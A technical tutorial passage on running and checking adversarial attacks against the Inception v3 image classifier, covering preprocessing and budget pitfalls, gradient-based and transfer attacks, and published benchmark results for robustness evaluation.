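The last common fault is leaving the model in training mode, which is how PyTorch creates every network. In this mode, dropout, which makes a network rely less on any single value, sets a random half of the final 2,048 numbers in torchvision's model to zero and doubles the rest. Batch normalisation, which rescales each filter's output, uses the images in the current batch instead of the averages from the checkpoint that it uses in testing, so a picture's predicted label can depend on which other pictures are in the batch.

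PyTorch users prevent this by calling the model's eval() function, and TF-Slim has an is_training setting for the same purpose, which Google's notebook *TF-Slim Walkthrough* explains. Training mode is easy to spot in torchvision's model because it returns two sets of logits, one of them from an auxiliary classifier that exists only to help training. It is harder to spot in timm's version, which normally has no auxiliary classifier and no dropout, so running the same batch twice gives the same logits. A tester can detect the fault in timm's version by running one image in two different batches and checking whether its logits change.

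A tester who has run images through the model in training mode has to reload the weights as well as call eval(). In that mode, batch normalisation updates its stored averages every time images pass through, so the model in memory no longer matches the file.

### Converting the budget

A perturbation budget has to be on the same scale as the numbers the attack changes. If the preprocessing divides each value by s, a change of ε on the 0 to 1 scale becomes ε / s. Subtracting a mean doesn't change the budget, because it shifts the original and altered images equally.

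Take the usual transfer budget of 16/255, or about 0.0627. On the −1 to 1 scale s is 0.5, so the budget becomes 0.125. After torchvision's normalisation it is 0.0627 / 0.229 = 0.274 for red, 0.280 for green and 0.279 for blue. The third column shows what happens if the tester enters 0.0627 regardless of the scale:

| Values the attack changes | Correct entry for 16/255 | Real budget if the entry is 0.0627 |
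|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 16 | About 0.06/255 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0627 | 16/255 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.125 | 8/255 |
| After torchvision's normalisation | 0.274 to 0.280, depending on the colour | About 3.6/255 |

In the last row, the attacker has less than a quarter of the stated budget. This mistake makes any model look more robust than it is, and it's hard to detect from the results because a weak attack and a strong defence both produce a low success rate. The opposite mistake, such as entering 0.28 for an attack that works on the 0 to 1 scale, allows a perturbation of about 71/255, which would be plainly visible.

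Beginners have long been confused by the pixel scale when setting ε. In the 2018 mailing-list thread *are eps values hard coded?*, a user of the attack library CleverHans asked why an ε of 0.2 noticeably damaged the images. Ian Goodfellow replied that "0.2 is really big" (it is 51/255 on the 0 to 1 scale) and told the user to check the pixel scale.

Attack libraries also differ in how they scale ε. Torchattacks requires images between 0 and 1 and takes ε on that scale. In MindArmour, ε is a proportion of the data range, according to MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method*. The correct value is therefore 0.0627 even for images between −1 and 1, as long as the tester also enters those limits. Converting it to 0.125 by hand would double the actual budget to 32/255.

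The limits on valid pixel values need the same conversion. After torchvision's normalisation, red runs from −2.12 to 2.25, green from −2.04 to 2.43 and blue from −1.80 to 2.64. If the attack software clips these values to between 0 and 1, it raises every below-average value to the average, which damages the image even without an adversarial perturbation. An L2 budget doubles on the −1 to 1 scale, but no single number converts it exactly for torchvision's normalisation, because the three colours have different divisors.

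It's simpler to avoid the conversion by putting the normalisation inside the model as a first layer, as ylhz's code does, so that the attack only handles values between 0 and 1. This also works with torchvision's model if the added layer applies ImageNet normalisation and transform_input stays on. Whichever method the tester uses, they should subtract the original image from the attacked one on the 0 to 1 scale and multiply the largest difference by 255. For this budget, the result shouldn't exceed 16 by more than a rounding error.

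### Checks before the first attack

The most useful check is to reproduce the published accuracy on unaltered images, using the publisher's own preprocessing. torchvision's 77.294% corresponds to exactly 38,647 correct answers out of 50,000, and its top-5 figure to 46,725. A few images may switch between correct and incorrect because software differs in how it decodes files or rounds numbers, but a gap of half a percentage point is 250 images and needs an explanation.

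A small sample can't replace the full set of 50,000 images. With 1,000 randomly chosen images, chance alone can move the measured accuracy by about 2.6 points in either direction. A sample this size is enough to reveal a label shift, but not a different resizing method or the difference between torchvision's weights and Google's. If the attack itself will use a subset, the tester should report the clean accuracy on both that subset and the full set.

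Running the attack code once with a budget of zero is also worthwhile. Accuracy should stay exactly the same. If it falls, the code is altering images in some way other than the attack, for example by clipping valid pixel values.

Accuracy is an average, so two different models can have the same score. A stricter check is to compare all the logits for one fixed image with those from a trusted copy of the same release. The image should be colourful and not square, so that swapped channels and squashed proportions will show up. Saving the array of numbers that enters the network, along with the picture, helps locate the cause of a mismatch. If two copies produce the same logits from the array but different logits from the picture, their preprocessing differs. If the logits from the array differ too, the cause is the weights, the settings or the code. The tester must match the classes before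 comparing, since a 1,001-output model has one extra logit at the front, and should expect tiny differences from rounding.

The tester should record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short string calculated from its contents that changes if even one byte does. Keras checks the weights it downloads against the hash 9a0d58056eeedaa3f26cb7ebd46da564. PyTorch includes only the first eight characters of its hash in the file name, so the tester should calculate the full one.

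A hash identifies a file, not a model's behaviour. Hugging Face's *inception_v3.tf_adv_in1k* page lists timm's adv model as both a .safetensors file and an older .bin file, and the two have different hashes even if every weight is the same. Two testers with the same file can also get different results if one of them left transform_input off. The record should also include the library version, the preprocessing, the transform_input setting and the scale on which the attack applied its budget.

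## Attacks that use the model's gradients

White-box attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Some try to maximize the loss within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size, while others look for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

### A single step

Near the original image, a perturbation δ raises the loss by about Σᵢ δᵢgᵢ, where gᵢ is the slope for value i. The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible without changing any value by more than ε. Each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. The best choice is +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative, which raises the loss by about ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|. Doing this for the whole image gives the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

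x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ(x, y) is the full list of slopes and y is the correct label. The attack needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, plus a final clip that keeps every value between 0 and 1.

An example with invented numbers shows why such a crude step can work. Suppose a score measures how far a wrong class is ahead of the correct one, and behaves like the weighted sum in the linear explanation of adversarial examples, with weights of size 0.001. A step of 8/255 then raises the score by about 8.4, while a step of the same size with random signs typically moves it by only about 0.016 (one standard deviation). The first step would leave a correct class that was 5 ahead about 3.4 behind, and a step of 4.8/255 would have been enough to draw level.

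In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the loss for the target label t, so the plus becomes a minus: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

Unlike a weighted sum, a real network has slopes that change as the image changes, so the slopes at the starting point may be inaccurate by the end of a large step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, found that on some datasets the method could not fool a model on every image even with a very large ε. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the method to demonstrate linearity, not to test defences, and advise against using it as the only attack. It remains a quick first check. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on attack strength, so a model that fails it can't be called robust.

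### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the slopes again and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised a version that starts from a random point near the original image, now usually called projected gradient descent or PGD. The random start is almost the only difference between the two. For an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows:

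1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to every value in the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a step size α in the direction of the sign of its slope.
4. Bring back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step until the steps run out, and return the best image found along the way.

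*Torchattacks* (2020), the paper that introduced the software library of the same name, condenses the loop into one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

With a budget of 4, a pixel value that starts at 100 on the 0 to 255 scale can end up anywhere from 96 to 104. If it is at 103 and a step of 2 takes it to 105, the projection returns it to 104. A value that starts at 254 can't go above 255, whatever the budget.

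With an L2 budget, each step follows the gradient, scaled to a fixed length, instead of the gradient's sign. If the perturbation becomes longer than ε, the projection scales it down to length ε. A targeted attack again uses the target's label and subtracts the step. If the tester changes the label but still adds the step, the attack pushes the image away from the target.

The step size α has to suit the number of steps. Large steps make pixel values jump back and forth across the allowed range, while small steps may not change the image enough to fool the classifier before the attack ends. A random start can also put a value at the wrong edge of the range, 2ε from where it needs to be, so the number of steps times α should be at least 2ε. For a budget ε of 16/255 and steps of 1/255, that means at least 32 steps.

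An attacker can also use more computation by restarting from several random points and counting a success if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended at widely separated points but with very similar losses. This led them to conjecture that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. The images were far smaller than those Inception v3 takes, and even that many restarts could have missed a very rare point with a higher loss.

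### The first tests on Inception v3

In Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 tests on the full validation set, the fast gradient sign method halved Inception v3's top-1 accuracy at a budget of just 2/255, but then made little further progress until the budget passed 32/255. The same team gave exact figures for a normally trained Inception v3 in a follow-up paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). The iterative attacks started from the original image and moved each value by 1/255 at a time, taking 5 steps for a budget of 4/255 and 20 for 16/255. These are the top-1 accuracies that remained:

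| Attack | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative method, away from the correct class | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The figures count any wrong label as an error, so the attacks that aimed at the least likely class didn't have to reach it.

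The one-step method (top row) is slightly less effective at 16/255 than at 8/255. A larger perturbation limit still allows smaller changes, but the one-step method uses the full limit and overshoots.

In the middle row, the basic iterative method left about a quarter of all images correctly labelled at 16/255. The attack in the bottom row, with the same step size and number of steps, left almost none. The basic iterative method therefore missed adversarial examples that existed within the budget for nearly all of those remaining images. Anyone who ran only that attack would have greatly overestimated Inception v3's robustness.

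### Looking for the smallest perturbation

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, left the budget open and searched for the smallest perturbation that makes the model output a target label t. The L2 version of their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared length of the perturbation. The second is a penalty for missing the target, where Zᵢ is the logit for class i:

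f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. With κ set to zero, the penalty disappears as soon as the target has the highest logit, and the attack then only minimizes the size of the perturbation. A larger κ requires the target's logit to exceed every other logit by at least κ.

The altered image must also keep its values between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step can confuse optimisers that remember earlier steps. Clipping inside the formula can trap a value at the edge, where its slope is zero. Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems with a change of variable:

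x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image, and the optimiser can search over w freely.

The constant c sets the weight given to reaching the target relative to keeping the perturbation short. If c is too small, the perturbation stays short but the attack never reaches the target. If c is too large, the attack reaches the target with a longer perturbation than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always worked but found longer perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds. When they compared possible penalties, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or up to 200,000 steps for one image.

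Carlini and Wagner also built L0 and L-infinity versions of their L2 attack. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least, until the attack fails. The L-infinity version penalises only changes above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% whenever every change is below it. All three versions round the result to whole pixel values. If the rounded image no longer fools the classifier, a search changes one value at a time until it does.

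To test the attacks on Inception v3, they took 1,000 images that the network labelled correctly. They treated the untargeted case as the easiest of many targeted ones, which they approximated by sampling 100 target classes. The table gives the average size of the successful perturbations, on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Attack | Measured by | Any wrong label | Average target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
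| Carlini and Wagner, L0 | Pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Iterative gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.01 (99% success) | 0.03 (98% success) |
| Fast gradient sign | L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.064 (2% success) | Never succeeded |

Every attack listed without a percentage succeeded on all 1,000 images. These attacks set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the sizes are more informative than the success rates. An L-infinity change of 0.004 is about one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and 48 pixels are about 0.05% of the picture.

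Carlini and Wagner also state that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to give an image any desired label. Their averages don't fully support this, since flipping that bit changes a pixel by 0.004 and the average target label needed a change of 0.006. It is unclear which checkpoint they attacked, because they give its top-5 accuracy as 96%, while the common releases reach about 94% on a single crop.

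DeepFool, the other L2 attack in the table, is much simpler. At each step it treats the network as linear and calculates the image's distance to the boundary with every other class. For class k this distance is |fₖ| / ‖wₖ‖₂, where fₖ is the difference between that class's logit and the original class's, and wₖ is the gradient of that difference. The attack moves the image straight to the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes. Because the image can end up exactly on a boundary, the attack then enlarges the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

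On GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, against 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison favors DeepFool because the fast gradient sign method had to use a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Carlini and Wagner's attack produced perturbations about a third as large as DeepFool's.

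Researchers later designed attacks to get similar results with less computation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) introduced DDN, which needs no search over c. After each gradient step, it resets the length of the perturbation, making it 5% shorter if the current image fools the model and 5% longer if it doesn't. Its developers tested it on Inception v3 with between 100 and 1,000 steps. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), DDN came first for untargeted attacks in a 2018 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

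Two attacks from 2019 focus on the boundary between classes. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* introduced FAB, which refines DeepFool's approach and adds random restarts close to the original image. The attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and follows the boundary back towards the original. In L0 tests on defended models, it succeeded on nearly every image, while older L0 attacks often failed.

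### Auto-PGD and the choice of loss

PGD is still the usual choice for fixed budgets, but its results depend on settings the tester has to choose. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed many misleading results to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, requires the tester to choose only the number of steps.

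Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move. It checks its progress at fixed checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the last checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. The attack therefore explores widely at first and later searches near the best image it has found. It also uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous move.

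The trouble with cross-entropy is visible in its gradient. If pᵢ is the probability of class i and zᵢ its logit, then

∇ₓJ = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ

When the model is almost certain of the correct label, 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. Small slopes don't weaken an attack that uses only their signs, but a computer's limited precision may round them to exactly zero. A slope of zero has no sign, so the attack leaves the corresponding pixel value unchanged.

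Multiplying all of a model's logits by 100 can reduce its loss gradients to zero without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein found a defended CIFAR-10 model whose gradients were almost all zero, and PGD was ineffective against it. When they divided the model's logits by a constant, PGD succeeded far more often.

Carlini and Wagner's penalty uses differences between logits, so it doesn't have this weakness to the same degree. It still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits, and extreme scaling could cause trouble there too. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

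DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 12 and the next two have 9 and 6, the loss is −(12 − 9) / (12 − 6) = −0.5. It is still −0.5 if every logit is multiplied by 100. The loss becomes positive once a wrong class has the largest logit.

Croce and Hein compared the attacks by the average robust accuracy of 43 defended models, which is lower when the attack is stronger. With the cross-entropy loss, the average was 54.84% under the best version of ordinary PGD and 54.00% under Auto-PGD. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss lowered it to 48.53%, so changing the loss helped much more than changing the step-size rule. The small gap between PGD and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fits Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that PGD is hard to beat, as long as the attacks use the same loss. Carlini and Wagner's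 loss did nearly as well as DLR on average, at 49.46%, but far worse on some models.

Vanishing gradients might also explain the odd result on Inception v3. An attack that aims at the least likely class starts with a large gradient, because 1 − pₜ is close to 1 when the model gives the target label a probability near 0. An attack that moves away from the correct label can start with almost no gradient. However, this explanation may be wrong, because standard training for Inception v3 includes label smoothing, which discourages predictions with probabilities very close to 1.

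A tester can guard against this problem, whatever its cause, by aiming at several wrong labels in turn and counting a success if any attempt works. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying both targeted and untargeted attacks for this reason. AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, aims at nine wrong labels for each image.

### Which attacks rank best now

Most new attacks beat their predecessors in their own developers' tests. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks more fairly, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Its ImageNet test used 5,000 validation images, an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models. An attack would score 100% if, for every image, it matched the smallest perturbation found by any attack.

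For L-infinity on ImageNet, the targeted version of Auto-PGD came first with 99.2%. DDN came first for L2, and σ-zero, a newer attack designed for L0, came first for that norm with 99.8%. Nearly all the best attacks separate the gradient's direction from its size, and those that came first reduce their step size as they run.

The basic iterative method scored 98% for L-infinity on ImageNet, slightly more than untargeted Auto-PGD. Its failure on a quarter of the images in 2016 was therefore probably due to something about that test rather than the method. The fast gradient sign method scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10, among the worst of the L-infinity attacks.

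Carlini and Wagner's attack didn't rank in the top five for any norm. Most implementations run 10,000 steps for each value of c, so the limit of 2,000 passes stopped it early. The ranking is good evidence that the attack is slow, but weaker evidence that it finds worse perturbations when given enough time.

Targeted Auto-PGD for L-infinity and DDN for L2 are sensible first choices for attacking Inception v3, although this ranking didn't include that model and attacks published since 2024 may do better. Researchers still use the same families of attack. For example, the white-box tests in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) include AutoAttack, Auto-PGD, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

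The ranking applies only to attackers who have the target model's weights. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025), Auto-PGD fooled a ResNet-34 on 99.6% of images, but the same altered images fooled Inception v3 only 20.8% of the time.

### Signs that an attack is failing

Published results show roughly what a tester should expect from an undefended Inception v3. Carlini and Wagner needed an average change of 0.004 to get a wrong label, about a quarter of a 4/255 budget. Kurakin and colleagues reduced accuracy to 5.5% at 4/255 with five steps. If a modern attack with 100 steps leaves accuracy much higher than that, the tester should suspect the attack or its settings before concluding that the model is robust.

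One of the simplest checks on an attack is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can change every pixel value by any amount can replace the picture with one from another class, so an iterative attack should succeed on every image. On a 0 to 1 scale, an ε of 0.5 is enough to turn any image into the same plain grey square, so accuracy at that ε should be no better than guessing, which is 0.1% for 1,000 equally common classes. Some of the code in AttackBench failed this kind of check. One library's version of a boundary attack succeeded on only about 38% of CIFAR-10 images with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

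When an attack fails with an unlimited budget, the tester should next check the loss for a single image after each step. The loss should mostly rise in an untargeted attack and fall in a targeted one. If it stays flat from the start, this suggests that the gradient is zero, so the tester should print the gradient and try a loss based on logits. If the loss jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help.

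The loss can also still be improving when the attack ends. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives an automatic test for this. The test records the best loss so far at every step and measures how much it improved over the whole run. If 1% or more of that improvement came in the last 10 steps, the attack needs more steps or larger ones. Another test checks whether the attack found an adversarial example and then lost it. Several popular libraries returned the final image even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

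Comparing attacks image by image can reveal other faults. A many-step attack shouldn't do worse than a single-step one, and no attack should become less effective when its budget grows. If random noise or a targeted attack fools the model on images where the untargeted attack failed, the untargeted attack has missed adversarial examples. The 2016 results on Inception v3 would have failed that last check.

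Finally, the tester can double the number of steps and see whether the success rate changes. Carlini and colleagues estimate that for ImageNet at 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run 1,000, so a test has little reason to stop early.

An attack can appear to have converged and still miss adversarial examples. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defended CIFAR-10 model with a published accuracy under attack of 48.4%. PGD reduced this to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250 steps, and more steps made no further difference. Repeating the attack three times then reduced accuracy to 7%. A different attack, which worked back from misclassified images, reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack a few times reduced it to zero.

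## Attacks made on one model and used on another

An attacker who has neither Inception v3's weights nor query access can still download another ImageNet model as a surrogate, alter images to fool it, and hope that they also fool Inception v3. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) explains that this can work because different models learn similar decision boundaries around the same image.

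The boundaries aren't identical, though, and an attack that does very well on the surrogate may do badly elsewhere. Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 and tried the altered images on three other networks. They used 1,000 validation images that all the models classified correctly. These are the success rates:

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
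|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| Iterative, 10 steps | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Momentum, 10 steps | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

The iterative method fooled Inception v3 every time but transferred less well than the single-step method. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Around any image there may be small regions where only the surrogate is wrong, and an attack that repeatedly follows the surrogate's gradient can get stuck in one. As they raised the number of steps from one to ten, the iterative method's success on the other networks gradually fell. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet models, also found that fewer steps transferred better.

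The iterative method sometimes transfers better than the single-step method. With Inception v4 as the surrogate and Inception v3 as the target, the iterative method succeeded on 35.8% of images and the single-step method on 32.7%.

### The 2017 competition

Several of the best-known transfer methods grew out of a contest that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest, in which teams submitted programs for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks or defences. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences, which the attacks couldn't query. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers randomly chose a maximum pixel change of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255 and allowed 500 seconds of computing. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107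 defences.

The organisers wanted photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, so they collected new ones, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 images for development, which transfer studies still use, and kept 5,000 secret for the final. Because a classifier proposed the labels, these images are probably easier than ordinary ImageNet photographs. That would explain why the ordinary Inception v3 checkpoint got 96.2% of ylhz's 1,000 images right, if those are the development images.

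A team that included Dong won both attack tracks. Its untargeted attack had an average success rate of 78% across the defences, compared with 35% for the single-step method, the best of the organisers' baselines. But the winning attack succeeded on only 14% of images against the defence it did worst against. The runner-up had almost the same average and a success rate of at least 34% against every defence.

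### Momentum

The winning team's method keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

The total g starts at zero. Dividing each new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its slopes, stops a step with unusually large slopes from dominating the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. If μ is 0, this is the ordinary iterative method. On Inception v3, Dong and colleagues found that transfer was best with μ at about 1, which adds up all the gradients so far. The step size α is the budget divided by the number of steps.

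Suppose that, over three steps, the scaled slopes for one pixel value are +3, −1 and −1. The iterative method moves the value up once, then down twice. With μ at 1, the running totals are 3, 2 and 1, so the momentum method moves it up all three times. Dong and colleagues measured the angle between successive updates and found that momentum made the direction more stable. They argue that this helps the attack escape small regions where only the surrogate misclassifies the image.

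They also note that steps in the same direction add up to a larger perturbation in L2 terms, even though the L-infinity budget is the same. This may account for some of the gain over the iterative method, but it can't explain why momentum beats the single-step method, which already moves nearly every value by the full budget.

### Changing the image at every step

Another way to discourage overfitting is to show the surrogate a slightly different version of the image each time. Cihang Xie's team came second in the competition's defence track with a defence based on randomisation. In Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, random resizing and padding, which had already served as a defence, became part of an attack:

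xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(T(xₜ), y)))

Half the time, T leaves the image alone. The rest of the time it enlarges the 299 × 299 image to a random size below 330 × 330, then pads it with zeros to 330 × 330, placing it at random within the frame. The attack computes the gradient through this transformation but applies the step to the original image. Input diversity also works with momentum, as these success rates on 5,000 images show:

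| Attack | From Inception v3 to Inception v4 | From ResNet-152 to Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | 23.5% | 34.4% |
| Iterative | 14.8% | 20.8% |
| Input diversity | 35.5% | 53.8% |
| Momentum | 36.6% | 50.1% |
| Input diversity and momentum | 63.9% | 78.9% |

Transforming the image every time, instead of half the time, tends to improve transfer further but makes the attack weaker on the surrogate.

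Later methods average the gradient over several points near the current image. Variance tuning, from 2021, corrects the gradient by adding the average gradient in the neighbourhood minus the gradient at the image. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the image's own gradient cancels out, leaving only the average. Averaging should smooth out the surrogate's local irregularities and keep the slope that other models are more likely to share.

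A related approach is to look for a wide region of high loss instead of a narrow peak. If the target's loss surface is shifted slightly from the surrogate's, an image in the middle of such a region is more likely to stay misclassified. MEF, a 2025 method, searches for these regions by checking the worst points near the current image as well as the image itself.

### Attacking several models at once

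If one image fools several surrogates, it is more likely to exploit a weakness they share. Dong and colleagues combined the models by averaging their logits:

z(x) = Σₖ wₖ · zₖ(x)

Here zₖ is the list of logits from model k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The attack then treats z as the output of one large model. With momentum, images made by attacking Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152 together succeeded against Inception v3 87.9% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the best single surrogate. Averaging the models' probabilities instead gave 83.3%, and averaging their losses gave 81.9%.

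The winning untargeted entry attacked eight networks together, seven of which were versions of Inception or Inception-ResNet, including the adv, ens3 and ens4 checkpoints described earlier. Adversarially trained models were harder to fool. Even when made on an ensemble of six other networks, the momentum attack fooled ens4 on only 40.3% of images. That figure overstates how well the attack transfers, because one of the six was ens3, which has the same architecture as ens4 and similar training.

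### The 2026 benchmark

By 2026, researchers had published more than a hundred transfer attacks, often with different settings. In February, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of them under common settings. They used the 1,000 competition images, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks. The surrogate was ResNet-50 unless a method required something else. The input-diversity row below includes momentum. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

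| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 99.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| Single step | 49.2% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Input diversity | 98.7% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| Variance tuning | 99.6% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

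OPS, also from 2025, combines image transformations with random perturbations around the current image. It scores almost as high on Inception v3 as on the surrogate. Some of the comparison paper's authors also developed attacks it tests, but not MEF or OPS, so the top results don't favour their own work.

Newer attacks are not always better. Ten of the benchmark's 21 other gradient-based attacks from 2021 or later do worse than variance tuning on Inception v3. DEM, a 2020 method that transforms the image, reaches 91.0%, and only two of the 15 later methods in that group beat it. Eight of them beat it on ViT, so testing only on Inception v3 would hide much of the progress since 2020.

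Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of some newer methods to unfair comparisons in the original papers, which left out strong baselines or compared attacks of different kinds. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025), which tested 23 attacks against 11 defences, also identifies problems with earlier evaluations. One example is ATTA, a 2021 method that trains a network to transform the image. It scores 39.9% on Inception v3 in the benchmark, barely more than plain momentum. *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack* (2021) had already noted that ATTA's published baseline results differed from those in other papers. But it also says that ATTA's developers had released no code and too few details to reproduce the method, so a benchmark's reimplementation could be weaker than the original.

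Attacks run with the same settings can also require different amounts of computation. If an attack averages 20 gradients at each step, ten steps take 200 backward passes, while plain momentum needs ten. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack uses. Until they do, readers can use the benchmark to see which methods transfer best, but not which transfer best for the computation they use.

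Inception v3 is one of the four surrogates in the ensemble test, so its scores of over 99% for several methods are white-box results. The paper says that adjusting the models' weights or gradients works better than averaging them equally, but its table gives little support for this. Simple averaging has an overall success rate of 66.8%, compared with 67.1% for AdaEA, which adjusts the weights. Three other methods of this kind do worse than simple averaging.

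One of those three, CWA, averages 39.7% on the four transformers, while simple averaging gets 54.4%. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) builds both attacks on the iterative method instead of momentum, and there CWA does better, averaging 30.5% on nine transformers against 20.3% for simple averaging. The ranking of ensemble attacks may therefore depend on the settings.

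### Ordinary errors that look like successful attacks

The benchmark also includes an adversarially trained model that Wong, Rice and Kolter published in 2020. Weak attacks score surprisingly high against it, with 39.7% for the iterative method, 40.0% for the single step, 40.6% for momentum and 41.4% for input diversity. On Inception v3 the same four attacks range from 17.7% to 57.1%. If they were really fooling the adversarially trained model, their scores against it should differ much more.

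A better explanation is that the model gets many of these images wrong even without an attack. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, including those the model misclassified before the attack, and they don't report its accuracy on unaltered images. The lowest success rate for any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%. The model's error rate on unaltered images is unlikely to be much higher than that, because attacks seldom correct a model's mistakes. It could be lower if some images are so close to a decision boundary that almost any perturbation of this size changes their label.

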